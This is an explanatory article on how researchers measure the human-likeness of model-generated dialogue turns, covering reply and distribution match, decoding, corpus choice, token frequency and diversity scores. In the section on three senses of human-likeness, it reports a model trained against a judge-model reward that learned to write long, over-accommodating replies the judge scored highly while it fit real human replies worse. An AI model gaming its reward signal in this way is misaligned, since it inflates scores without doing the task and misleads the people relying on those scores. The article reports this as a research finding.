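# Evaluating generated dialogue continuations: frequency, diversity, perplexity, BLEU and BERTScore as measures of human-likeness

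## Dialogue continuations and what "human-like" can mean

A dialogue continuation is the next turn in a conversation, whether a person or a language model produces it. To test how closely a model's conversation resembles a person's, researchers cut a recorded conversation at some point, give the model the turns before the cut (the context) and let it write the next one. The person's actual next turn in the recording is the reference, also called the ground-truth reply.

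In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) split each conversation after every turn, so a dialogue of n turns gave n − 1 pairs of context and reply. This produced 76,052 examples from the 11,118 training dialogues in DailyDialog, a corpus of everyday English.

Much of the current interest in the task comes from user simulation, in which a model plays the human side of a conversation so that developers can train and test assistants without recruiting people for every round. Reading tens of thousands of replies by hand is impractical, so researchers use automatic scores. Five common ones are the frequency of certain words, the diversity of the output, its perplexity (roughly, how predictable the text is), and two measures of closeness to the reference, BLEU and BERTScore. Whether any of these scores shows that a model talks like a person depends on what "like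 a person" means and on decisions evaluators make before computing them.

### Basic terms

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is the unit of text that a model or metric counts, either a word or a piece of one. Suppose that after the question "Are you coming tonight?" a model gives "yeah" a probability of 0.3, and that after "yeah" it gives "sure" a probability of 0.1. Multiplying these token probabilities gives the reply "yeah sure" a probability of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The probability of a longer text is also the product of its token probabilities, each based on the text before it.

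An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. For example, "let's do" and "do something" are the two 2-grams, or bigrams, in "let's do something". An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. Programs compute it from the words that occur nearby in a large body of text, so words with similar surroundings get similar numbers. A contextual embedding also depends on the sentence the word appears in, so "bank" gets different numbers near "river" than near "loan".

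Backchannels and fillers add no facts, but they matter a great deal in conversation and are among the most frequent expressions in spoken language. A backchannel is a short signal of listening, and a filler is a sound that marks hesitation or holds the turn. *Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Wang, Lao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of both from Switchboard, a corpus of transcribed American telephone calls. One speaker explains that the family has saved its newspapers for years because of the Boy Scouts, using the filler "uh" before finding the next word. The listener twice responds with the backchannel "uh-huh" without taking over.

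### Three senses of human-likeness

Researchers use "human-like" in at least three senses. *Reply match* means that the model gives the same reply as the person did in that context. *Distribution match* means that the model's language has the same distribution as people's over many contexts. *Judged human-likeness* means that human judges take the model's reply for a person's, or prefer it to a person's.

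An invented example shows how far these can diverge. In a set of phone calls, there are 100 points where a speaker pauses in mid-story. The listeners said "uh-huh" at 50 of them, "yeah" at 30 and "oh really" at 20, and nothing in the context indicates which reply will come. A model that always outputs "uh-huh" matches the real listener's reply 50 times. A model that draws the three replies at random in the human proportions matches it only about 38 times (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38). The first model therefore scores higher on reply match but does badly on distribution match, where the second is perfect. A judge who read one reply at a time would have no reason to object to either model, but one who heard a whole call would probably notice the first model's repetition quite soon.

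Each sense sets its own test of validity for a metric:

- A metric is valid for reply match if replies score higher the more nearly they say what the person said.
- It is valid for distribution match if the model's value approaches the human value when, and only when, the model's spread of language approaches the human spread.
- It is valid for judged human-likeness if it ranks replies, or models, in the order that human judges do.

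Real systems show the same divergence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write as a particular user would. They rewarded one version for covering the content of the user's real reply, and another for writing replies that a judge model found hard to tell from the real one. They then showed people a user's earlier messages with one real and one generated reply and asked which the user had written. On a corpus of chats with AI assistants, people picked the generated reply 50% of the time after training for content and 57% of the time after training for indistinguishability. On Reddit threads there was little difference (52% against 50%), so training for content does not always make replies less convincing to people. The divergence was sharper for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had no special training for the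 task. On Reddit its long replies covered many of the points in the real comments, which raised its similarity score, but the judge model rated them as unlike the user's writing because they were wordy and read like an assistant's.

Gandhi and colleagues found that a score for reply match can rise while other measures get worse. They rewarded a model when a judge model rated its reply as close in meaning to the reference and complete in its information. The ratings climbed throughout training, but the average log-probability that the model gave to people's real replies (closer to zero is better) fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 when the model wrote out its reasoning first. In a blind comparison over 100 contexts, two annotators never preferred these models' replies to the real ones. The models had learned to write long, over-accommodating replies that the judge rated highly, so the rising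 score was not good evidence of reply match either.

Distribution match always means a match on some chosen set of features. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with real ones on features such as the number of turns, the number of words per turn and the rate of accepted recommendations. The simulators that drew on real conversations came visibly close to people on these features, although statistical tests still separated them. But a classifier trained to recognise simulated conversations gave them an average probability of 0.004 of being human. A much simpler classifier, which used only single words and word pairs, was right 92% of the time, so the simulators roughly matched the shape of human conversations but not their vocabulary. *Deep Persona* (Dror, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2026) chose other features, including emotional fit and variety of feeling,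 and measured how far a model's profile lies from the centre of the human profiles, allowing for how much people differ from one another.

Human judgments of human-likeness depend on the judge and on the question asked. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators saw a real and a simulated dialogue for the same user profile and tried to pick out the real one. They succeeded over 98% of the time against general-purpose models, but only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, against a simulator tuned for the purpose. In *MIMESIS* (2026), large commercial models were rated highest for how closely their writing style matched that of humans (3.92 out of 5 for Claude Opus 5, against 3.70 for a much smaller tuned simulator), but the small simulator's conversations were harder to tell from human ones.

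Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that fooling judges is the wrong target. They discuss a test in which judges took a GPT model for the human 70% of the time. If the two were indistinguishable, the figure would be 50%, so the judges were telling them apart rather well but attaching the wrong label. The best way to win such a test is to give the most typically human reply every time, which no population of people does. This objection is sound when judges see one reply at a time, but weaker when they see many replies from the same source, because they can then notice a lack of variety.

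### The one-to-many problem

Reply match has its own difficulty, because a conversation rarely has one correct next turn. In an example from *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe et al., 2016), one friend asks what the other wants to do tonight, and the other suggests a movie. The real reply was "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A model might answer "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" This makes sense, but it takes the opposite position and shares no words with the real reply, so BLEU, which counts shared n-grams, gives it 0.

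Researchers call this the one-to-many problem: many different replies suit the same context, so a good one may share nothing with the reference. BLEU came from machine translation, where the source sentence fixes most of what a correct output must contain. A context fixes much less. Kang and colleagues express the reason as a mixture. Write c for the context, u for the next utterance, and z for everything about the speaker that the context leaves open, such as mood, beliefs and aims. The probability of an utterance is then an average over the possible speakers:

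p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

When the context reveals little about z, many kinds of speaker remain possible, so the range of likely utterances is wide. The reference is one sample from that range.

Scoring against one reference adds noise, and it can also favour models that produce generic replies, which moves the ranking of models away from human judgments. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) gives the example of a reported burglary. The reference reply is "When was the break-in?", and replies such as "Was anything stolen?" are just as good but may score lower. A bland "I don't know" can benefit because it consists of common words that appear in many references.

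A dialogue context can have many suitable replies. This variation does not harm a comparison of distributions, where the evaluator hopes to find different replies. Judges can also accept a reply that nobody in the recording gave.

### Choosing the corpus and the context

Which people a model has to resemble depends on the corpus. Speakers in spontaneous conversation hesitate, interrupt each other and give backchannels much more often than characters in films and television. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) notes that scripted corpora contain fewer fillers than spontaneous speech, though writers intend the scripts to sound natural when read aloud. *Conversational Feedback in Scripted versus Spontaneous Dialogues* (2023), which compares subtitles with spontaneous conversation in eight languages, explains that writers produce scripts to tell a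 story, so hesitations, overlapping talk and backchannels mostly appear when the plot needs them. A model that never says "uh-huh" could therefore match film subtitles well but telephone calls badly. Written exchanges such as Reddit threads raise a similar problem because people have time to compose them.

Chats between people and AI systems are plentiful, and their human turns are real, but people talk differently to machines. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026), second-language learners held spoken conversations with human partners and with an AI. Conversations averaged 66.5 turns with people and 22.2 with the AI, while the learners' own turns grew from 12.1 words with people to 18.0 with the AI. Fluent typists may behave differently from learners speaking aloud. Still, a model that perfectly matched the human turns in these chats would resemble people talking to a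 machine, with long turns and little quick exchange.

Studies differ in how much context they give the model. Wang, Lao and colleagues gave their models two turns. Gandhi and colleagues gave all the turns before the cut, so their contexts range from one turn to nearly a whole dialogue. More context rules out some replies and so eases the one-to-many problem, but it does not reliably raise scores. Wen, Luo and Mou (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, ran the same models with one turn of context and with several. They measured BLEU-2, which counts single words and bigrams. With the longer context, the pretrained model T5-small rose from 8.74 to 9.49 on DailyDialog, but an older recurrent network fell from 5.31 to 4.74 on film subtitles.

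Evaluators can also supply facts about the speaker, which can change one sense of human-likeness without changing the others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave their simulator the user's earlier messages, a short summary of the user's traits, or both. With the summary alone, the judge found the replies about as human as before, but they were less similar to what the user had actually said.

### Generating the replies

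A model's probabilities do not yet make a reply. A decoding method has to choose the tokens, and there are several:

- Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step.
- Beam search keeps a fixed number of promising partial replies, extends them all, and returns the most probable.
- Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability. Restricted versions draw only from the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling) or from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share p (nucleus sampling).

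The decoding method strongly affects the scores. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 openings of web pages and measured the perplexity of the continuations, which is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability per token. Human text scored 12.38. Greedy decoding scored 1.50, beam search 1.48 and unrestricted sampling 22.73, while nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 came close to human text at 13.13. Greedy decoding also left 73.66% of the passages stuck in a repeating loop, against 0.28% of human ones. The model is old and the passages ran to as many as 200 tokens, so such loops should be rarer in short dialogue turns. Still, any model's score depends on its decoding method as well as the model itself.

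Comparing models that used different decoding methods is risky because the method also affects the scores. Wen and colleagues tested six models on a cleaned corpus of film subtitles and decoded all but DialogBERT greedily. DialogBERT did not work properly with greedy decoding, so they sampled from it instead. It had the most varied bigrams and the lowest BLEU-2 of the six, but we can't tell how much of either result is due to the model rather than the sampling. Decoding can also give poor text a human-like perplexity. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) describes a method that draws some tokens at random from the vocabulary and then picks the rest to keep perplexity near the human level.

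A single generated reply per context cannot show whether the model would have said something else on another try. Kang and colleagues therefore generated eight continuations per context, and *An Equal-Size Hard EM Algorithm for Diverse Dialogue Generation* (2022) used ten to compute its BLEU scores. Several samples also make scores steadier. However, most corpora record only one human reply to each context, so an evaluator can compare the model's variety with people's across contexts but seldom within one.

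Length is the last choice at this stage. Without a length constraint, a model may write far more or far less than a person would. For example, GPT-2 stopped immediately after the opening when beam search kept 64 or more partial replies. Length strongly affects metric scores. Liu and colleagues split 100 Twitter replies by how much their length differed from the reference. BLEU-1, which counts matching single words, averaged 0.172 for differences of about six words or less and 0.101 for larger ones. Human ratings of the two groups hardly differed, at 2.66 and 2.57 out of 5.

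One remedy is to force each reply to the length of its reference. This removes the penalty, but it also reveals to the model how much the other person is about to say, which no one knows in a real conversation. For backchannels, the length almost gives away the reply, since a one-word reply can hardly be anything else. If the model generates freely, every score also depends on whether it stops at the right point. Wang, Zhang and colleagues took a middle course during training and penalised only replies whose length fell outside a band around the real one.

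### Preparing the text

Transcribers and programmers decide what counts as a word before anyone computes a metric. Many language researchers treat fillers and backchannels as noise and delete them, which helps with tasks such as parsing sentences but makes it impossible to test whether a model uses them as people do. When transcripts keep them, the spelling has to be consistent, because an exact-match score records a miss if a transcriber writes "uhm" and a model writes "um". A tokeniser may split "uh-huh" into several pieces, so that one backchannel counts as several tokens. Japanese has no spaces between words, so an evaluator must either run a program that finds word boundaries or count characters, and the two give different totals. Evaluators also need a rule for what counts as a turn. In the Boy Scouts example, the listener's "uh-huh" falls in the middle of the speaker's sentence. Counting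 it as a turn produces contexts that break off in mid-sentence, but ignoring it loses the backchannel.

The last check is whether the test conversations also occur in the training data. Wen and colleagues found that 23.15% of the test items in DailyDialog, and 34.49% of those in a common version of the OpenSubtitles film corpus, were identical to training items. The causes were mundane. DailyDialog's makers had gathered it from English-learning websites that probably shared material, and OpenSubtitles listed versions of the same film separately. To find near-copies as well, they computed the share of words that two texts have in common,

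R(u, v) = 2 |u ∩ v| / (|u| + |v|),

for the contexts and for the replies, and kept the lower of the two values, so that a common "hello" with different answers did not count as a copy. Removing test items with a value above 0.80 cut the BLEU-2 of the same model from about 34 to about 8 on DailyDialog, and from 15 to 3 on OpenSubtitles. One of the memorised items shows what had been going on. Given only "Nice to see you, Patrick", the model replied "Bob! I hear your team won the match", which is the reference word for word and includes a name that nobody could have guessed. Scores like these measure memory, and they corrupt reply match above all. Cleaning the split does not settle the matter for models pretrained on the web, which may have read the same pages there.

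### The five scores and the three senses

None of the five scores involves a human judge, so each can be evidence of judged human-likeness only where a separate study has shown that it agrees with judges on the same kind of data. The table therefore lists the sense of "human-like" that each score addresses by construction.

| Score | What it compares | Sense it could bear on |
|---|---|---|
| Token frequency | How often chosen words, such as fillers, occur in the model's replies and in people's | Distribution match |
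| Diversity (distinct-n) | The number of different n-grams relative to the amount of text, for the model and for people | Distribution match |
| Perplexity | The probabilities a model gives to people's real replies, or to generated text | Distribution match; on real replies, also reply match |
| BLEU | The n-grams of the generated reply and of the reference | Reply match |
| BERTScore | The contextual embeddings of the tokens in the generated reply and in the reference | Reply match |

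## Token frequency: comparing how often words occur

Token frequency is the simplest of the five scores because it needs only counting. An evaluator picks a word, or a class of words such as fillers, counts it in the model's replies and in people's, and divides each count by the amount of text:

rate per 100 words = 100 × occurrences / total words

If a set of replies has 8,000 words and 240 of them are fillers, the rate is 3 per 100 words. Some papers write this as 3%, others as 30 per 1,000 words.

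### Choosing the unit

Words are the usual unit, but they can hide a great deal when the model's turns are longer than people's. Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, had language models write telephone conversations to match 200 from Switchboard. In one set, Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced about 0.68 "oh" per 100 words against 0.57 for people, which looks like a near match. But its turns averaged 78 words against 14 for people, and 77% of them began with "oh". At the human rate and turn length, a person says "oh" about once in twelve turns. (Claude's per-word rate implies an "oh" in only about half of its turns, so the two counts probably cover different parts of the conversations.)

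The share of turns that contain a filler has the opposite weakness, because a long turn has more chances to contain one. *SpokenUS* (2026), which describes a simulated caller for training voice assistants, models the chance of a disfluency as rising with utterance length. If each word is fluent with probability b, an utterance of L words contains at least one disfluency with probability 1 − b^L. With b = 0.96, that is 34% for ten words and 87% for fifty, though the rate of disfluency per word is the same.

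Word frequency in Japanese can be measured per 100 characters, but the result then depends on spelling, because the same sentence takes fewer characters when the writer uses more Chinese characters.

Counting backchannels per 100 of the listener's own words can mislead, since a listener who says nothing but "uh-huh" has a rate of 100. One solution is to divide by opportunities, the moments when a listener could have responded. Wang, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts versus Rules*, did this for τ-Voice, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer on the phone. The program considered a backchannel at 1,277 points in 20 calls and produced one at 13 of them, or 1.0%. The number of opportunities can also change. When the researchers made their own simulated caller interrupt more, the agent had fewer pauses in which anyone could respond.

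### Putting an interval round a rate

A rate from a sample needs an interval to show how much it might change with other conversations. The bootstrap, a method that resamples the data, gives one:

1. Draw conversations at random from the sample, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Add up the fillers and the words in the drawn conversations and compute the rate.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
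4. Take the range that holds the middle 95% of the rates.

Resampling should draw whole conversations, not single tokens, because some people hesitate far more than others. Suppose 20 conversations of 500 words have 5 fillers per 100 words overall, but half of them have 9 and the other half 1. Resampling tokens treats the 10,000 words as independent and gives an interval of about 4.6 to 5.4. Resampling conversations gives about 3.2 to 6.8, which is four times as wide and much closer to the true uncertainty. If the same speaker appears in several conversations, it is better to draw speakers.

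Wang, Khasanova and colleagues tested how well prompts control disfluency by telling GPT-4o-mini to hesitate in "roughly half" of its sentences and then in "most sentences". Fillers and repetitions together came to 34.7 per 1,000 words in the first condition and 37.7 in the second. Resampling the conversations 2,000 times gave intervals of 28.9 to 40.6 and 30.2 to 45.1, which overlap so much that the stronger instruction may have made no difference.

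### The target is the human rate

A higher filler rate is not better in itself. Suppose that people use 12 fillers per 100 words, model A uses 5 and model B uses 19. Both models differ from the human rate by 7 fillers per 100 words, so they are equally far from it, but treating a higher rate as more human-like would favour B.

They are equally far only by subtraction, however. People use fillers 2.4 times as often as A, while B uses them about 1.6 times as often as people, so by ratio B is closer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, use a score that behaves like a ratio. For a model value M and a human value H, they compute

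Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

which is 100 when the two are equal and falls as either one exceeds the other. Model A gets 59 and model B gets 77. Neither scale is wrong. A difference suits a question about how many fillers a listener will hear or miss, and a ratio suits comparisons across words of very different frequency. The safest course is to print the human rate beside the model's, so that readers can see the direction and size of the gap.

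Zhou and colleagues collected three batches of conversations from different people doing the same tasks and compared the batches with each other. The batches scored 87.4 on average for communication style, which includes politeness and turn length, so evaluators should not expect a model to reach 100.

The choice of human corpus can matter more than the choice of model. In *Evaluating Spoken Language Features in Conversational Models*, Silem, Fleig and colleagues (2025) found that filled pauses such as "um" and "uh" made up 1.11% of the words in CANDOR, a corpus of video calls between strangers, and 0.25% in their version of Switchboard. A model that matched the CANDOR rate would therefore use fillers over four times as often as the speakers in Switchboard.

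### Comparing whole frequency lists

A single rate covers only the words an evaluator thought to count. Other measures compare the full list of words with their frequencies.

**Log ratio.** This compares one word at a time, and evaluators can compute it for every word and sort the results:

log ratio = log₂(model rate / human rate)

A log ratio of zero means equal rates, +1 means the model uses the word twice as often as people do, and −1 means half as often. In the phone study, GPT-4, when prompted to use "oh", did so 1.19 times per 100 words, compared with 0.57 for people, a log ratio of about +1.1. The log ratio is undefined when a count is zero. The usual fix is to add a small constant to both counts, but the choice of constant affects the result. If people say "uh-huh" 103 times in 10,000 words and a model never does, adding 0.5 gives −7.7 and adding 1 gives −6.7. The log ratio is also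 unreliable for rare words, since three occurrences against one give 1.6, a difference that could be due to chance.

**Jensen-Shannon divergence.** This gives one number for two whole distributions. Let P(w) be the share of the human text that consists of word w, let Q(w) be its share of the model's text, and let M(w) be the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂(P(w) / M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂(Q(w) / M(w))

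where the sums run over all words. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no words. Take the listeners who said "uh-huh" 50% of the time, "yeah" 30% and "oh really" 20%, and count each reply as one item. Against a model that always says "uh-huh", the divergence is about 0.31.

A word that only one side uses causes no trouble, because M(w) is still above zero. Sample size affects the divergence, because two samples from the same people never have quite the same word counts. The divergence between them is therefore above zero, and it is larger when the samples are small. An evaluator should split the human conversations in two, compute the divergence between the halves, and compare the model's figure with that, using equal amounts of text. Topic also has a strong effect on the divergence. If the people talked about recycling and the model about cooking, it will be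 high even if both talk in the same way. Counting only function words, fillers and backchannels reduces this effect.

**Zipf slope.** Rank the words from most to least frequent. In most human text the frequency falls roughly as a power of the rank,

f(r) ≈ C / r^s

so a plot of log frequency against log rank is close to a straight line with slope −s. For natural language s is near 1. If the commonest word occurs 6,000 times and s = 1, the word at rank 100 occurs about 60 times, and if s = 1.2 it occurs about 24 times. A steeper slope than the human one means that the model leans harder on its commonest words. The slope depends on the amount of text and on the ranks included in the fit, so both should be the same for model and people. It also ignores which words are which. A model that replaced every "uh-huh" with "certainly", and had no other use for "certainly", would have exactly the same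 slope as before.

### Position, function and clustering

All these measures treat text as a bag of words, so a model can match every frequency and still put the words in the wrong places.

The position of fillers is the easiest feature to check. When Wang, Khasanova and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to use fillers, it put 63% to 67% of them on the first word of the turn and was fluent after that. The share on the first word was 53% to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and only 18% to 38% for GPT-5. It was 11% to 16% for a simple program that inserted fillers at random word boundaries. The study had no human recordings, so it shows that the models differ but not which is closest to people.

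Silem and colleagues compared where models and people place filled pauses. They fine-tuned (trained further) a French and an English model on spoken conversation and looked at the part of speech of the word before each filled pause. Their score is exp(−KL), where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is related to the Jensen-Shannon measure. A score of 1 means that the model's distribution is the same as the human one. Before fine-tuning, filled pauses were 4.05% of the French model's words, close to 3.29% in the human reference corpora, but the placement score was only 0.25. After fine-tuning, the placement score rose to 0.80, but the rate moved slightly further from the human one, to 4.78%, so the model would seem to have become worse if only the rate were measured.

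A word's function is harder to count than its frequency. In human calls, "uh-huh" usually stands alone and the other person keeps talking. The models in Mayor and colleagues' study often followed it with a full turn, so it no longer worked as a backchannel.

One measure of how fillers cluster in a conversation is the variance of the number of fillers per turn divided by the mean. The ratio is 0 if ten turns contain one filler each, and 9 if one of the ten turns contains all ten fillers. Placing fillers independently at a constant rate per turn gives 1. Wang, Khasanova and colleagues found ratios of 0.60 to 1.00 for prompted models, so the fillers were spread at least as evenly as they would be by chance, and 1.15 to 1.29 for the random-insertion program. They expected human speech to be clustered, since people stumble more in complicated sentences, but did not verify this. Even if it is,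 the program's higher ratio is weak evidence of naturalness, because the program inserts fillers independently at each word and the excess over 1 probably comes from some turns being longer than others.

### Finding the words with a list

Most studies find fillers and backchannels by matching text against a word list. This method takes little effort and is repeatable, but it produces several kinds of error.

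Many words that can hold the turn or signal listening also have other uses, such as "well" in "she sings well", "right" in "turn right" and "so" in "so tired". The guidelines for annotating Switchboard by hand separate filled pauses, discourse markers and editing terms, a distinction that a list of strings cannot make. Even short lists can overlap. Silem and colleagues counted "um" and "uh" as filled pauses but also gave both as examples of feedback words, so a turn consisting only of "um" could count as both a hesitation and a sign of listening.

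String matching also introduces errors. A search for "um" without word boundaries finds it in "maximum", "album" and "document". Even with word boundaries, most search tools find the filler "uh" inside the backchannel "uh-huh", because they treat a hyphen as a boundary. Models often write dashes without spaces, which joins a filler to the neighbouring word, so Wang, Khasanova and colleagues treated the dash as a word separator to avoid missing fillers.

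These errors would matter less if they affected both sides equally, but they often don't. Suppose "right" occurs twice per 100 words in both the human and the model text. If 70% of the human cases are listening signals and 20% of the model's are, because the model mostly writes "you're right" and "right away", the true rates are 1.4 and 0.4. To correct for this, an evaluator can read a random sample of matches from each side and estimate the precision, the share of matches that are real. Reading some unmatched text gives the recall, the share of real cases that the list finds. Then

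corrected rate = list rate × precision / recall

The choice of word list can change a result by more than any of this. *DUPLEXGEN* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that fillers are 3.88% of the words in Switchboard, about fifteen times the 0.25% that Silem and colleagues give for filled pauses. The two teams used different versions of the transcripts and presumably different lists, since "filler" often includes expressions such as "you know". Their figures for repetitions are close, however (1.39% and 1.22%). Wang, Lao and colleagues, who counted 127,672 backchannels and fillers in Switchboard and a second corpus, MapTask, also used their own selection of expressions. Filler rates are comparable only if they come from the same list and the same kind of transcript.

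### Common words in earlier dialogue models

The dialogue models of the late 2010s had a cruder frequency problem in that they used common words far too often. In *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2019) found that "i" was the first word of 72% of a model's test replies, against 14% of the human replies in its training data. "Not" made up 5% of the model's tokens and 1% of the human ones.

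They traced this to training. A model receives a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, for each token it fails to predict. Common tokens come up so often that their penalties dominate the total, and the model learns to favour them. Once a reply starts with "i", few continuations are likely, and the result is often "I don't know". To correct this, they weighted each token's penalty. In one version the weight is 1 − f / f_max, where f is the token's frequency and f_max is that of the most common token, and the weights are then rescaled to average 1. The most common token therefore contributes nothing, and a token half as common gets a weight of 0.5 before rescaling. The weight depends on how common a token is, not on how far the model overuses it, so it doesn't steer the model to the human rate. The researchers judged success mainly by distinct-n, a measure of variety, along with BLEU and human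 preferences.

### Word rates in recent models and human conversation

Recent models write varied sentences, but in conversation they still use words at different rates than people do. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to turn written dialogues into spoken style and compared the result with Switchboard. In 127,786 words of generated user speech, fillers such as "um" made up 3.50% of the words, close to the 3.88% for people, but stuttered repetitions made up 0.43%, less than a third of the 1.39% for people. The assistant's speech had almost none of either (0.38% and 0.01%), by design. The comparison covers only totals, so it doesn't show whether the fillers occur where people would put them.

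Mayor and colleagues tested models on whole phone conversations. They gave the models the instructions that Switchboard's callers had received, along with each caller's age, gender and education, and told some versions to use "oh", "okay" and "uh-huh" to make the conversation sound natural. The table shows rates per 100 words in the main part of the conversation, calculated from the study's regression estimates.

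| Conversations | Words per turn | "oh" | "okay" | "uh-huh" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (people) | 14.0 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4 | 52.7 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, told to use the markers | 56.4 | 1.19 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 83.6 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, told to use the markers | 78.3 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Vicuna, told to use the markers | 16.7 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
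| Wayfarer, told to use the markers | 19.1 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The instruction raised "oh" past the human rate but had little effect on "uh-huh", which even the best version used about a seventh as often as people did. Other words were far too common. For example, GPT-4 with the basic prompt began 24% of its turns with "absolutely". The two smaller open models, Vicuna and Wayfarer, came closest to human turn length, but they wrote each conversation in one go while the others wrote turn by turn, so the procedure may explain the difference. All these models are now old.

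Newer models don't produce many fillers unprompted either. Given no instruction about disfluency, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Pro Preview produced none in Wang, Khasanova and colleagues' 299 test turns, and GPT-5 produced 0.55 per 1,000 words. With the strongest prompt, the rates per 1,000 words rose to 35 for GPT-4o-mini, 75 for Gemini and 74 for GPT-5. Whether these rates are too high depends on the human figure used for comparison. GPT-4o-mini's rate is close to the 38.8 per 1,000 that Kim and colleagues report for Switchboard, and the other two are nearly double it, but all three are far above the 2.5 per 1,000 that Silem and colleagues found.

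Models' broader vocabulary tilts towards politeness and agreement. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared 178,824 utterances from chatroom conversations between eight models with 319,816 typed by crowd workers, using LIWC, a program that measures the share of words in categories such as negation or emotion. The models used fewer words of disagreement and negation and more words about thinking and achievement, while people used more social, emotional and informal words. The differences are highly significant (p < 0.0001), but with so many utterances even tiny differences would be, so the p-values are weak evidence that the differences are large. The human utterances were also typed chat between paid strangers, some of them playing assigned characters.

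Zhou and colleagues asked 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks and had 31 models play the same customers. Polite wording appeared in 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns and 15.3% of people's, and uncertain wording appeared in 14.6% of GPT-4o's turns and 7.3% of people's. Length may explain some of these gaps, since longer turns have more room for such wording, and only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) also found that polite expressions dominated the simulated users' vocabulary, whereas real users mostly wrote about deliveries and other practical problems.

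Results for hedging are less consistent. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found much more uncertain language in synthetic conversations than in real ones (effect size 0.72, where 1 is the maximum), in line with GPT-4o's result. But in Zhou and colleagues' tests, UserLM-8B, a model built to simulate users, expressed uncertainty in only 3.0% of its turns, less than half the human rate.

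Prompting a model to correct such rates can disturb others. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on the differences they had found and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to human values, but the overall index of similarity to humans, which also covers task outcomes and ratings, fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

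## Diversity: how varied the replies are

Diversity scores measure how much a whole set of replies repeats itself, whereas frequency counts compare words one at a time. Diversity scores became popular in the mid-2010s, when dialogue models often answered with stock phrases. In one test in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015), four sentences, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of a model's replies to lines from films.

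"Diversity" can refer to three different quantities:

- *Test-set diversity* is the variety across a whole test set, with one reply per context.
- *Multi-response diversity* is the variety among several replies to the same context.
- A *type count* is the number of different items of one class, such as the number of different fillers a model uses.

The terms "test-set diversity" and "multi-response diversity" come from Stasaski and Hearst (2022), *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*. A model that answers every context differently, but always gives the same answer to the same context, has high test-set diversity and no multi-response diversity. A model that picks at random from the same ten stock phrases for every context has low test-set diversity but may give ten different replies to one question. Either model might use only one filler. Most formulas work for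 both kinds of diversity, because an evaluator can treat the replies to one context as a small test set and average the scores over contexts.

### Distinct-n and entropy

Li and colleagues introduced the most common diversity score, distinct-n:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of tokens

Suppose a model gives the reply "i do not know" in 100 contexts. The output has 400 tokens but only 4 different words, so distinct-1 is 4/400, or 0.01. It has three different bigrams ("i do", "do not" and "not know"), so distinct-2 is 3/400, or 0.0075. Some authors divide by the number of n-grams instead of the number of tokens. Each reply contains three bigrams, so this version of distinct-2 is 3/300, or 0.01. The two versions differ most for short replies, and papers should state which one they use.

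Distinct-1 is the same as the type-token ratio, which psychologists had long used to study children's speech.

Distinct-n ignores how evenly a model uses its words. An output of 397 "yeah" and three other words once each also has 4 types in 400 tokens and a distinct-1 of 0.01. Entropy separates the two cases. If p(g) is the share of all n-grams in the output that are the n-gram g, then

H = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g)

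where the sum runs over all the different n-grams. For single words, the "i do not know" output has an entropy of 2 bits and the "yeah" output about 0.08 bits. The quantity 2^H is easier to read, because it gives the number of equally common words that would produce the same entropy. It is 4 for the first output and about 1.05 for the second. Entropy also works on whole replies. The phone listeners, whose three replies had shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, have an entropy of 1.49 bits, equivalent to 2.8 equally common replies. A model that always says "uh-huh" has an entropy of 0, equivalent to one.

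### Self-BLEU

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, applied BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1, to a model's own output. For N replies s₁ to s_N,

self-BLEU = (1/N) Σ BLEU(sᵢ, all the other replies)

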